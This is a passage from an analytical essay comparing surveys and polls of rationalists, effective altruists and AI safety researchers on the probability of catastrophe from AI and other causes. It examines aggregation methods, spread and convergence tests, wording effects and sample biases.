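In the comments on that announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the headline figure should have been the mean of the synthetic forecasts, 9.7%. If the forecasts stand for worlds we might live in, he is right. Suppose half the possible worlds have a 1% risk and half have a 49% risk. Out of 200 such worlds, 50 end in catastrophe, so the overall probability is 25%, which is the mean. The geometric mean of odds is 9%. If 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%, as in Bates's own results, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than the headline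 figure of 1.6%.

The analogy with aliens fails at the same point. Ted Sanders, another commenter on Schukraft's announcement, observed that the expected number of alien civilisations can be high even when there are probably none. This can't happen with a probability of catastrophe, because averaging over one's uncertainty about it gives another probability. After rereading the essay, Sanders found the geometric mean more sensible as a way to pool survey answers.

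Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds in the same discussion. He said it had performed best in predicting complex events, and that the arithmetic mean gives too much weight to a few people with high estimates. If one person in ten answers 100%, the arithmetic mean is at least 10%, whatever the other nine answer. He thought the essay's core mistake was to treat the answers to different steps as independent.

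Suppose Priya gives each of six steps a 90% probability and Omar gives each 20%. Priya's overall estimate is 53%, Omar's is 0.006%, and their mean is 27%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, there are 64 possible combinations, and only two match what Priya or Omar believes. The mean of all 64 is 2.8%. Mixing the answers cuts the mean to about a tenth of its original value, even though neither person has changed their mind.

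Bates acknowledged that the method fails easily when answers to different steps are correlated. When a reader asked how much this mattered, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing answers from different respondents. The mean was then about 17% and the geometric mean of odds 2.3%, so mixing explains some of the gap between 1.6% and 23.2%, but not most of it.

Most of the difference comes from asking people about six steps rather than one outcome. Sevilla would have combined people's overall estimates using the geometric mean of odds. That gives 2.3% if each person's overall estimate is the product of their six answers, and 23.2% if it is the number they gave when asked directly. Some respondents may have been too cautious to put any step near 100%, which lowers the product. Others may have given direct answers that their own reasoning didn't support. The survey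 results don't establish which set of answers to trust.

A more basic limitation is that the 1.6% doesn't show convergence among the 42 people. The method treats their disagreement as the uncertainty of one imaginary forecaster, and according to Bates almost all of them put the risk higher than 1.6%.

### Four tests of convergence

People who claim that careful reasoners converge on an estimate of AI risk could mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

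Estimates pass the quartile test if their interquartile range is narrow. Any cut-off is arbitrary, but a reasonable one is that the upper and lower quartiles differ by no more than 20 percentage points and by no more than a factor of three in odds. Both conditions are needed because a range of 1% to 10% meets only the first, and a range of 37% to 63% meets only the second.

A group passes the threshold test if at least three quarters of its members give estimates on the same side of a line, such as 10%. That may be enough agreement for a decision if everyone above the line would support the same policy. Whoever runs the test has to choose the line before looking at the answers, because any group would pass if the line were set low enough.

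The trend test measures whether the spread narrows over time when similar people answer the same question again. Percentage points alone can mislead here too. If the middle half of a group's estimates moves from 20–60% to 2–10%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 8, but the upper quartile's odds are still more than five times the lower quartile's, compared with six times before. The group has become less worried without agreeing much more. The spread can also narrow because people who disagreed have stopped taking the survey.

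The expertise test is whether people with more forecasting skill, or more exposure to the arguments, agree more closely than others. A difference in averages doesn't show this. The self-described experts in Bates's survey averaged 39.1% when asked directly, against 23.2% for all respondents, but they may not have been closer to one another. Skill and exposure may also lead to different estimates. If skilled forecasters cluster around 1% and specialists around 30%, each group agrees internally, but the odds they give differ by a factor of more than 40.

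Only the threshold test gives any information about whether the risk is high. A group whose members all answer between 0.5% and 1% easily passes the quartile test.

A group can pass one test and fail another, as these two invented groups of nine do:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75%, 90%, 97% | 4%, 6%, 7%, 8%, 9%, 11%, 12%, 13%, 20% |
| Interquartile range | 20% to 75% | 7% to 12% |
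| Odds ratio between the quartiles | 12 | 1.8 |
| Number above 10% | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Quartile test | Fails | Passes |
| Threshold test, "above 10%" | Passes | Fails |

A journalist could truthfully report that everyone in Group A puts the risk above 10%, even though the group's interquartile range is 55 points, wider than the 50 points expected from answers drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. Group B's estimates are close to one another, but about half are above 10% and half are below.

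## What the LessWrong census shows

In the LessWrong census, estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe vary at least as much as random numbers between 0% and 100%. The question covers catastrophes from any cause, so it doesn't directly measure opinion on AI. But respondents also answer questions about physics, politics, global warming and the arrival of powerful AI, so their answers show whether they disagree about everything or only about some things.

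### Who runs the census and who answers

Scott Alexander ran the first census in 2009 and received 166 responses. He ran four more between 2011 and 2014, with 1,090 to 1,636 respondents each. A user called Elo opened the largest edition in 2016. The announcement, *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), encouraged readers to share the survey with friends who had weaker ties to the community, which probably helped it reach 3,083 people. Two small editions followed, with about 300 respondents in 2017 and 61 in 2020. Screwtape then revived the census and got 186 responses in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024.

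Turnout depends heavily on advertising. In *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape reports that 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week. A year later, mentions on two rationalist podcasts brought about as many people as a banner on LessWrong's front page. Screwtape promoted the 2024 census less because he had a busy December, so the fall from 558 responses to 279 doesn't mean the community halved.

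The catastrophe question received 161 answers in 2022, 493 in 2023 and 236 in 2024. If these were random samples of the community, the mean answers would be accurate to within about 5, 3 and 4 percentage points. But people choose whether to take part, and the mix of respondents changes. The share who had taken an earlier census rose from 25% in 2022 to 31% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. If returning respondents gave estimates 10 points lower than newcomers on average, the change in the mix from 2023 to 2024 would lower the mean by about two points even if nobody changed their mind.

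### An apparent fall in the risk

The mean answer to the catastrophe question dropped from 57.6% in 2023 to 38.7% in 2024. The drop is 7.5 times the standard error, too large to be random variation, but the change in the question's wording can explain it. The 2023 question asked for the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, under a heading that named a catastrophe. The 2024 question asked for the chance of suffering one, and Screwtape marked the results "fixed".

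If respondents in the earlier years answered the question and ignored the heading, subtracting their answers from 100% gives their estimates of the risk:

| Census | Mean answer | Quartiles of the answers | Mean risk | Quartiles of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 59.2% | 30%, 70%, 88% | 40.8% | 12%, 30%, 70% |
| 2023 | 57.6% | 30%, 65%, 80% | 42.4% | 20%, 35%, 70% |
| 2024 | 38.7% | 10%, 30%, 65% | 38.7% | 10%, 30%, 65% |

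After this conversion, the results for the three years look similar. The remaining drop from 2023 to 2024 is 3.7 points, or 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Some respondents may also have followed the heading and entered the risk. If the community's true average was 38.7% in both years, the 2023 result would occur if about one in six respondents did this.

A small decline would make sense even if nobody's view of the world changed. Screwtape points out that the deadline stays at 2100, so each year leaves less time for a catastrophe to happen. But if the risk is the same every year, two years without a catastrophe lower a 40% estimate only to about 39%, a change far too small to detect in samples of a few hundred people.

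An average near 40% is high. In the 2024 census, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that at least nine tenths of humanity would die. Specialists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 20% chance that more than one tenth would die.

### How far apart the answers are

The wording problem affects the averages but not the spread. If everyone enters the chance of survival instead of the chance of catastrophe, the standard deviation, the interquartile range and the odds ratio between the quartiles stay the same.

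| Census | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Odds ratio between the quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31.7 points | 58 points | 18 |
| 2023 | 32.9 points | 50 points | 9 |
| 2024 | 31.1 points | 55 points | 17 |
| Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 29 points | 50 points | 9 |

In all three years, the standard deviation was larger than it would be if the answers were evenly spread. The interquartile range and the odds ratio were the same as for evenly spread answers in 2023 and larger in the other two years. The estimates therefore fail the quartile test by a wide margin.

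Confusion over the wording can't be the main reason the answers varied so much in 2022 and 2023, because they varied almost as much in 2024, when the question and its heading matched. But people reading the older question in opposite ways could have made the earlier answers vary more than their beliefs did.

The spread shows no sign of narrowing, but three surveys in two years are a weak test for a trend, especially because different people answered each time.

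In each year, at least three quarters of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, assuming those in the first two years answered the question as written. They disagreed on whether a catastrophe is more likely than not. In 2024, half answered 30% or less, while a quarter answered 65% or more.

Jokes and careless answers explain little of this spread. The census usually includes an absurd question to catch them. In 2024 it asked for the probability that the Earth is flat, and the standard deviation of the answers was 0.4 percentage points. Four of the 246 people who answered gave more than 1%, and the highest answer was 4.2%. In 2023 two of 513 respondents gave a probability of nearly 100% that Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus, and one other gave 69.42%. If the same few people also answered the catastrophe question at random, they would barely affect its quartiles.

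### Where rationalists do agree

Respondents to the same census disagree much less about some other questions. The table shows selected results from 2024. Many-worlds is an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Cryonics is preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later.

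| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Standard deviation | Odds ratio between the quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts by DOGE | 20% | 10% to 30% | 18.9 points | 4 |
| Tariffs under President Trump | 30% | 20% to 50% | 20.6 points | 4 |
| Global warming | 95% | 90% to 99% | 20.7 points | 11 |
| Cryonics works | 10% | 3% to 30% | 27.1 points | 14 |
| We live in a simulation | 15% | 2% to 40% | 29.4 points | 33 |
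| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 30% | 10% to 65% | 31.1 points | 17 |
| Many-worlds is correct | 50% | 20% to 75% | 32.4 points | 12 |
| Aliens in our galaxy | 20% | 2% to 60% | 34.5 points | 74 |
| People reach the age of 1,000 | 25% | 4% to 70% | 35.3 points | 56 |

At least three quarters of respondents gave global warming a probability of 90% or more. The odds ratio of 11 between the quartiles looks large because 90% and 99% are far apart in odds, but most respondents agree that warming is real and differ in how certain they are. On the catastrophe question, the quartiles fall on opposite sides of 50%, so respondents disagree about whether to expect a catastrophe at all.

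The standard deviation for warming is as large as the one for tariffs, even though the middle half of the warming answers spans only nine points. A few very low answers can cause this. In 2023 the published standard deviation for warming was 44.9 points around a mean of 90.9%, but answers between 0% and 100% with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most about 29. At least one person must have typed a number above 100. The quartiles are therefore a safer measure of spread for this question.

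Opinion on warming has also converged over the years the census has run. Screwtape found that the share of answers in the 90–100% range had grown by roughly 20 percentage points, mainly because low answers had become rarer. He couldn't tell whether the doubters had changed their minds or stopped taking the survey.

The two political forecasts show that respondents can be unsure of an outcome and still give similar probabilities. Nobody knew in December 2024 what the incoming administration would do, but the odds at the upper quartile were only about four times those at the lower one. Short-term forecasts in the 2023 census had similar spreads. For example, the middle half of estimates ranged from 40% to 75% for OpenAI releasing GPT-5 by the end of 2024 (an odds ratio of 4.5), and from 60% to 75% for the Dow Jones index being higher in July 2024 than in December 2023 (an odds ratio of 2).

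News, past cases and market prices give people a common starting point on such questions. The catastrophe question has no comparable track record, and neither do the questions about aliens, the simulation hypothesis and lifespans of 1,000 years. Respondents disagree widely on all of these. This pattern suggests that rationalists converge when they share evidence, and that a shared method of reasoning isn't enough.

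Many-worlds is a useful check on this explanation because the community's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, defended it at length in the Sequences, the essays on which LessWrong was built. About 41% of the 2024 respondents had read all or nearly all of them, yet respondents as a group hadn't settled on his view. The median estimate was 50%, and the middle half of estimates ran from 20% to 75%, almost the same as in 2022 and 2023.

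### What the answers imply about AI

The results of the last three censuses contain no estimate of the risk from AI and no question about which catastrophe is most likely. They do imply an upper limit, since mass death from AI can't be more likely than mass death from any cause. If the 2024 respondents were consistent, at least half would have put the risk of mass death from AI at 30% or less, and at least a quarter at 10% or less. The limit doesn't apply to broader definitions of p(doom), which can include a future where AI takes control and people survive, or a catastrophe after 2100.

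There is no such lower limit, because someone who answered 65% may have been thinking mostly of AI or mostly of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. AI may well account for many of the high answers, since about half of the respondents felt at least loosely part of the AI alignment community, but the census can't confirm this.

Respondents agree more about when powerful AI will arrive. The census asks for the year of the singularity, a hypothetical point when technological progress, usually driven by AI smarter than humans, transforms the world beyond prediction. The upper quartile was 2150 in five consecutive surveys up to 2016 and 2060 in each of the last three. The median also fell sharply, reaching 2040 by 2024.

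Most of this shift happened between 2016 and 2022, when AI advanced quickly but the census published no answers to the question. The range covered by the middle half of answers has since widened, from 25 years in 2022 to 27 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, because the lower quartile moved from 2035 to 2032 while the upper quartile didn't change. Screwtape found this frustrating because he expected forecasts to converge as the date approached.

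The 2023 census also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do. The median answer was 2030, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 2026 to 2035. Some respondents said it had already happened, and Screwtape thought they had a point, given the question's wording.

Most respondents in 2024 expect transformative technology well before 2100, so the disagreement about catastrophe can't be explained simply by some people expecting powerful AI only after that date. At least three quarters of the 201 people who gave a singularity date chose 2060 or earlier. That is about 150 people, or 64% as many as answered the catastrophe question, so they would be a majority even if everyone who skipped the singularity question expects it never to happen. They must therefore disagree about how dangerous the technology will be, or about other risks.

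Responses to one statement in the 2023 census suggest the same split. Respondents rated, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), whether claims that the world will soon end are always exaggerated. The median was 2, but at least a quarter chose 4 or 5. For comparison, the claim that the moon landing was faked had an average rating of 1.0.

The Astral Codex Ten survey could give more precise figures because it is much larger. Its 2025 results post has no figures on AI risk, but Alexander published the individual answers of about 5,500 people, with some answers removed or grouped to protect anonymity, and invited readers to analyse them. If the 700 respondents who called themselves rationalists gave estimates as spread out as those in the LessWrong census, their mean would have a margin of error of about two points, half that of the 2024 census.

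### Does experience make people more accurate or consistent?

If careful reasoning leads people to similar estimates, people with more practice at it should agree more closely. A 2012 analysis, listed in LessWrong's index of surveys, linked participation in the community with less bias. Screwtape looked for similar effects in the recent censuses by comparing respondents on how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been in the community, whether they attended or organised meetups, and whether they had taken a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques.

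He first scored the 2023 census forecasts whose outcomes were known by the time he wrote up the 2024 results. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

The 80 people who answered every question scored 0.213 on average. Those who had read nearly all of the Sequences did no better, at 0.212. People with more than five years in the community scored 0.202, which implies about 0.224 for the rest. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, while the worst had read all or nearly all. With only half a dozen questions, luck plays a large part in such scores, and Screwtape didn't consider the differences significant.

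Screwtape's second comparison broke down the tariff and DOGE test by group. Respondents as a whole had mistakenly rated both events together as likelier than the cuts alone. People who had read nearly all of the Sequences avoided this mistake, with averages of 36% for tariffs, 23% for the cuts and 19% for both. Regular meetup attendees also avoided it, but people with more than five years in the community did not, averaging 17% for the cuts and 22% for both. Screwtape called the evidence a house of cards because he had tried many comparisons on small groups without choosing them in advance.

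His third test checked whether people's valuations were consistent. Respondents said how many dollars a month of LessWrong was worth to them, what they would pay for five extra IQ points, how many IQ points a year of using AI chatbots was worth to them, and how LessWrong compared in value with chatbots. The last three answers imply a dollar value for LessWrong, which should match the first answer. Among the 73 people who answered all four questions, the median mismatch was a factor of 33. It was 38 for those who had read nearly all of the Sequences and 21 for those with more than five years in the community.

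Some of the mismatch comes from the questions themselves. A person can reasonably value gaining five IQ points far more than avoiding the loss of one, as one respondent who works on alignment explained. Still, a median factor of 33 suggests that people estimating something unfamiliar may give a very different number when asked about it in a different way. The same could be true of catastrophe estimates. If so, some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone shared the same view of the world, because people have difficulty turning a vague belief into a number.

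### Do experienced members agree more closely?

None of these tests measures whether experienced members agree more closely with one another in their estimates, but Screwtape's figures for the tariff and DOGE questions allow a rough comparison. He published each group's mean, standard deviation and size, which are enough to calculate the standard deviation of everyone outside the group. The table gives the results in percentage points.

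| Question | Read nearly all of the Sequences | Everyone else | More than five years in the community | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | 17.5 | 22.9 | 17.4 | 22.2 |
| Cuts by DOGE | 17.7 | 20.0 | 14.7 | 20.3 |
| Both | 15.4 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 19.0 |

The experienced group has the smaller spread in all six comparisons. This is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because many people belong to both experienced groups and the same people answered the first two questions. Each group has between 38 and 73 members, so most of the individual gaps could be due to chance. Regular meetup attendees showed the opposite pattern on the DOGE question, with a standard deviation of 24.6 points, but there were only 15 of them.

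Lower estimates also account for part of the difference in spread. On the DOGE question, people with more than five years in the community averaged 17%, compared with about 27% for everyone else, and low averages tend to go with small standard deviations. Measured in odds, the long-standing members agreed about as closely as the whole sample. The middle half of their answers ran from 8% to 25%, an odds ratio of 3.8, compared with 3.9 for all respondents.

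At best, experience is associated with slightly closer answers on short-term political questions. Screwtape's published comparisons don't cover the catastrophe question, but the individual answers of respondents who consented are public, so anyone can test whether the same pattern appears there.

The 2024 data are the best place to start because the wording is clear. An analyst could split respondents at five years in the community and compare the two groups' medians, interquartile ranges and odds ratios. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, they could shuffle the group labels thousands of times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much. They should choose the dividing line and the measure of spread before looking at the data, because trying many combinations could produce a pattern by chance. They could then repeat the test with the 2023 answers,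 subtracted from 100%, and check whether the estimates of people with better Brier scores were closer to one another.

The same data could show how much of the disagreement concerns AI. If people who expect an early singularity give much higher estimates of catastrophe, concern about AI probably explains many of the high estimates. If expected singularity dates and catastrophe estimates are unrelated, other dangers or general pessimism may matter more.

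The 2024 sample is only large enough to detect fairly big effects. About 45% of respondents had been in the community for more than five years, so roughly 105 long-standing members and 130 newer ones answered the catastrophe question. The two groups' mean estimates would have to differ by about 8 points, or their standard deviations by about 4, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Even a clear difference wouldn't show that experience had changed anyone's mind, because people who find the community's views implausible may leave early. Following the same people over time would help. The census has an ID question that sometimes lets Screwtape match a person's answers across years, and 140 of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier edition. If he can match enough of them, he could check whether their estimates have moved closer together since they last answered.

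## What surveys of effective altruists show about priority and probability

Unlike the LessWrong question about catastrophe, the main survey of effective altruists names AI, but it asks how much priority AI risk should get. The answer depends on people's values and what they think money can achieve, as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. A few small polls on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, have asked for probabilities directly.

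### How effective altruists rank AI

The EA Survey began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity, according to the forum's entry *Effective Altruism Survey*, and Rethink Priorities now runs it. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited responses from anyone engaged with the community, "however loosely".

Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale. In the 2022 wording, a cause can deserve no resources, some resources, significant resources, near-top priority or top priority (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *EA Survey*). The published results on causes from 2022 to 2024 include no probability of an AI catastrophe, and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* lists no report on that subject.

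The survey does ask about the probability that ants can feel pain or have similar experiences. In 2022, 56% of respondents agreed that this probability is above 10%, and 32% that it is above 50%. The same format applied to AI would show directly how many effective altruists put the risk above a given probability.

About 1,850 people rated causes in 2024:

| Cause | Top priority | Near-top priority | Either |
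|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 40% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity (mainly preventing pandemics) | 15% | 47% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 34% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 14% | 19% |

The figures for "top priority" add up to 106%, so some people gave that rating to more than one cause. Someone who calls AI a top priority doesn't necessarily rank it above every other cause.

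Nearly a third of respondents did not rate AI as a top or near-top priority. In a smaller survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023–24, respondents divided the movement's resources between causes. Elsey and Moss estimate that no more than about 10% would give AI nothing. On average, respondents gave AI 23% and global health and development 30%.

Global health and poverty was clearly the top cause in 2015, when the survey first included a question about causes. AI has risen since then and reached the same level in 2024. Only AI and animal welfare rose in priority between 2022 and 2024.

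Highly engaged effective altruists favour AI more than less engaged ones do. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to long-term causes, a group that includes AI, biosecurity and nuclear security, and 13% gave it only to near-term causes such as global poverty. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26% and 31%. The gap persisted in 2024, when Rethink Priorities found that highly engaged respondents would give 39% of resources to long-term causes, compared with 30% for less engaged respondents.

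Highly engaged respondents grew from 44% of the sample in 2019 to 55% in 2022, which could explain a small part of AI's rise. If their share had stayed at 44%, about 35% of the 2022 respondents would have favoured only long-term causes, instead of 38%. AI's rating also rose among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents.

One reader pointed out that the engagement measure mostly reflects direct work for the movement, so a person who earns money to donate to global health may look less engaged while being just as committed. The survey team replied that other measures show the same pattern. For example, people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate part of their income also lean towards long-term causes. Another reader noted that most of the money for building the community goes to long-term causes, which may attract people who already favour them.

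### Why a high priority doesn't reveal a probability

Suppose three effective altruists, Lena, Tomas and Yusuf, are deciding how to spend $10 million. They agree that malaria nets would save 2,000 lives for that money. To compare this with work on AI safety, each of them calculates:

expected lives saved = probability of extinction from AI × share of that risk the money removes × 8 billion

| | Probability | Share of risk removed | Expected lives saved | Compared with nets |
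|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 16,000 | AI is better |
| Tomas | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | AI is better |
| Yusuf | 30% | None | 0 | Nets are better |

Lena and Tomas both rate AI a top priority, although his estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 25 times hers. Yusuf is far more worried than Lena, but he rates AI a low priority because he thinks nothing can be done.

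Lena would prefer AI safety to nets at any probability above 0.25%. If she also counted people who would otherwise live in future centuries, and expected them to outnumber people alive today by a thousand to one, the break-even point would drop to roughly one in 400,000. We could then infer almost nothing from her rating about how likely she thinks extinction is.

The EA Survey confirms that values affect the ranking. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, while 37% disagreed. Agreement with this view, a strong form of longtermism, correlated at 0.46 with preferring long-term causes to near-term ones and accounted for about a fifth of the variation in that preference.

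Two thirds of respondents were also comfortable supporting projects that were unlikely to succeed but would have a high impact if they did, and those people tended to rate AI higher. Highly engaged members were more likely to accept both ideas. They may rank AI higher because they care more about the far future or are more willing to support such projects, even if they think a catastrophe is no more likely than other members do.

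Concern for the distant future seems to matter in how effective altruists prioritise AI. In 2024, people who gave AI high ratings allocated nearly twice as much to long-term causes as people who gave it low ratings. One reader still doubted that AI belongs among long-term causes, since many effective altruists expect danger within ten years and could prioritise AI just to protect people alive today.

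### Lukewarm or divided?

AE Studio's 2024 survey appeared to contradict Rethink Priorities' results. The company recruited about 250 effective altruists through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. It looked for people who spend more than five hours a week working on a cause.

These respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. They gave AI an average of 3.84 on a five-point scale, close to "somewhat promising", but predicted that the community would give it 4.43.

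Respondents also misjudged one another's views on longtermism. About 30% thought the movement's shift towards long-term causes had been positive, while 35% did not. About 25% wanted those causes to be its primary focus, and 45% did not. Respondents had predicted that more than 40% would agree with each statement.

AE Studio concluded that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism. The result on the shift is too close to support even that conclusion. With 250 respondents, the five-point gap between the two sides is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The 20-point gap on primary focus is about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

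A researcher from Rethink Priorities objected that the community was divided, with its most engaged members strongly favouring long-term causes. An average can't show whether the community was divided, because it is the same whether everyone chooses the middle of the scale or half choose each end.

AE Studio replied that nearly all its respondents were highly engaged, whereas the EA Survey reaches a much wider group. Rethink Priorities then looked only at its own most active respondents, more than 500 staff of EA organisations and more than 800 people doing direct work. Both groups put AI and biosecurity first, so a difference in engagement can't explain the conflicting results.

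The difference in wording might explain the surveys' different results. AE Studio asked how promising a cause was, while Rethink Priorities asked how much priority it should have. "Promising" can suggest something new with room to grow, though that hardly fits global health, one of the movement's oldest causes. People may also reject AI as a "primary focus" because they want the movement to stay open to every cause, or because they dislike how it shifted toward AI, even if they support work on AI themselves.

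AE Studio found support in another Rethink Priorities survey, in which people dissatisfied with the movement gave their reasons. About 22% of them mentioned its choice of causes, and 16% mentioned too much focus on AI and other existential risks. These percentages cover only dissatisfied people, so they don't show what effective altruists as a whole prefer.

Answers to AE Studio's statement about the shift clustered around the middle, while answers to the EA Survey's statement on longtermism had two peaks, one on each side of neutral. Both results can be right because the statements differ. A person may hold a firm view on longtermism and none on what the rest of the movement should do. Rethink Priorities has the better evidence on how effective altruists rank causes, because its sample is larger and its question makes respondents think about resources.

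AE Studio also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. A LessWrong reader who had abandoned the questionnaire thought its length would skew the sample towards junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and 75% had done it for more than a year. But another reader used the company's public data tool and found that about 55% of researchers with a published paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with 75% of those without one.

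These researchers also misjudged their colleagues' views. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought the field did. If people in both communities think their peers are more worried or expect AGI sooner than is the case, anyone who adjusts their view towards the perceived consensus will overshoot the real one.

### Forum polls that asked for numbers

In *Forecasting thread* (September 2022), Lifland asked forum users to estimate, for each of five periods, the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in that period. The figures below summarise every answer the poll displayed.

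| AGI arrives | Answers | Median | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 40 | 87% | 75% to 95% | 3% to 99% |
| 2025–2029 | 42 | 75% | 54% to 90% | 3% to 99% |
| 2030–2039 | 43 | 65% | 44% to 75% | 3% to 96% |
| 2040–2059 | 41 | 46% | 25% to 53% | 2% to 87% |
| 2060 or later | 42 | 34% | 16% to 45% | 2% to 63% |

For every period, more than four fifths of the answers were 10% or higher, so this group passes a threshold test set at 10%. It fails the quartile test for every period because, even with the arrival date fixed, the upper quartile's odds are more than three times the lower quartile's.

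Most respondents thought a later arrival would be safer, and some thought much safer. One gave an estimate of 98% for arrival in 2025–2029 and 25% for 2060 or later. Katja Grace's estimate fell by two-thirds, from 12% to 4%. But two respondents gave their highest estimates for the last period.

People who agree about the danger of AGI arriving at any given date can therefore still differ in their overall estimates, because they expect it at different dates. Lifland gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving before 2025, 8% in 2025–2029, 28% in the 2030s, 25% in 2040–2059 and 38% later or never. Weighting the poll's medians by those figures gives an overall risk of about 49%. Someone who accepts the same medians but puts 60% on 2025–2029, 30% on the 2030s, 5% on 2040–2059 and 5% on later or never would get 68%.

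Lifland's own estimates fell less steeply, from 65% for the earliest period to 45% for the latest, and averaged about 50%. He divided the roughly 50% chance of a good outcome into a 10% chance that alignment turns out fairly easy, 20% that hard technical work solves it, and 20% that such work succeeds with a lot of help from governance and coordination. He thought more time would help with technical work but was less sure that it would improve coordination.

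He also posted the poll on LessWrong, as elifland. One respondent there gave higher estimates for late arrival than he expected, and said this was partly because he was imagining unusual histories. AGI might arrive in 2042 because people with later forecasts than his had been roughly right, or because an accident in 2025 had led to a ban that one country eventually broke. The second history seemed more dangerous to him, and he had little confidence in his figures for late arrival.

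One person voted twice, not realising that both sites fed the same poll. Two people appear to be in the results under two names each, but removing their extra votes changes no median by more than about three points. A bigger problem is that the poll attracted volunteers interested in AI risk, and their names appeared beside their answers, which may have discouraged unpopular views. The answers date from 2022, so they don't show what forum users think now.

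In Bates's survey from the same year, which drew partly on effective altruists, the self-described experts and the whole group gave similar answers on most of the six steps towards catastrophe. They differed most on whether a misbehaving AGI's power would grow until it permanently disempowered humanity, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group at 57%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* attributes almost all of the difference in overall risk to this step, but substituting only the experts' 76% raises the product of the whole group's estimates from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half the way to the experts' 29.6%. Bates suspected a selection effect, since people who find AI worrying are more likely to spend years becoming experts on it.

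After the EA Forum introduced built-in polls in April 2025, one user ran a set on AGI and "doom". Participants first chose the mildest outcome they would call doom, on a scale from mass suffering to greater prosperity and inequality. About 80% of the 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. Twelve then estimated the probability that AGI causes mass loss of life, and their median estimate was 15%. The median was also 15% for disempowerment without mass death and for doom overall.

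Twelve answers would be too few to estimate the forum's views precisely, even if they had come from a random sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for the forum's median would run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. The questions after the first two had only five to seven answers each.

One participant estimated a 15% chance of mass loss of life and a 60% chance of bloodless disempowerment. This person's p(doom) would be about 15% under the definition most other participants chose, and 75% if disempowerment also counted.

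The polls also asked what probability of doom would make developing AGI unacceptable. The median was 1%, far below the 15% that participants gave for doom. The participant who gave the 15% and 60% estimates set the limit at 80%. In a separate poll with 39 votes, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause if AI reached a particular threshold.

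## Polls of AI safety researchers and leaders

The forum polls drew volunteers interested in AI risk. Four other polls since 2008 have surveyed people who study AI risk or other global dangers, many of them professionally. The newest has the most complete figures on how widely the answers vary.

### The 2026 summit poll

In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked attendees of its Summit on Existential Security how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100, from any cause. The 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

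| | Summit, 2026 | LessWrong census, 2024 | Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of answers | 14% to 50% | 10% to 65% | 25% to 75% |
| Interquartile range | 36 points | 55 points | 50 points |
| Standard deviation | 24 points | 31 points | 29 points |
| Odds ratio between the quartiles | 6 | 17 | 9 |

The summit answers are closer together than random answers would be, but they fail both parts of the quartile test because their quartiles are more than 20 percentage points apart and differ by more than a factor of three in odds.

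The most common answers were between 20% and 29%. Nine people (15%) answered 70% or more, and at least six others answered between 50% and 69%. The top nine answers raise the mean considerably, and without them it would be between 23% and 28%, close to the median.

The group passes the threshold test at 10%, since about three quarters answered 14% or more. It would also pass a test for thinking that catastrophe is no more likely than survival, since at least three quarters answered 50% or less. Views within those limits can still differ widely, from thinking survival is about six times as likely as catastrophe (14%) to thinking the two are equally likely (50%).

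### Polls and statements since February

Later polls of alignment researchers have mostly covered other controversies. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* describes a panel of 14 researchers who rated 14 statements on an 11-point scale from disagreement to agreement. The topics included the value of benchmarks when AI systems can tell they are being tested, what AGI would mean for animals, and the risk that AI causes suffering on a vast scale.

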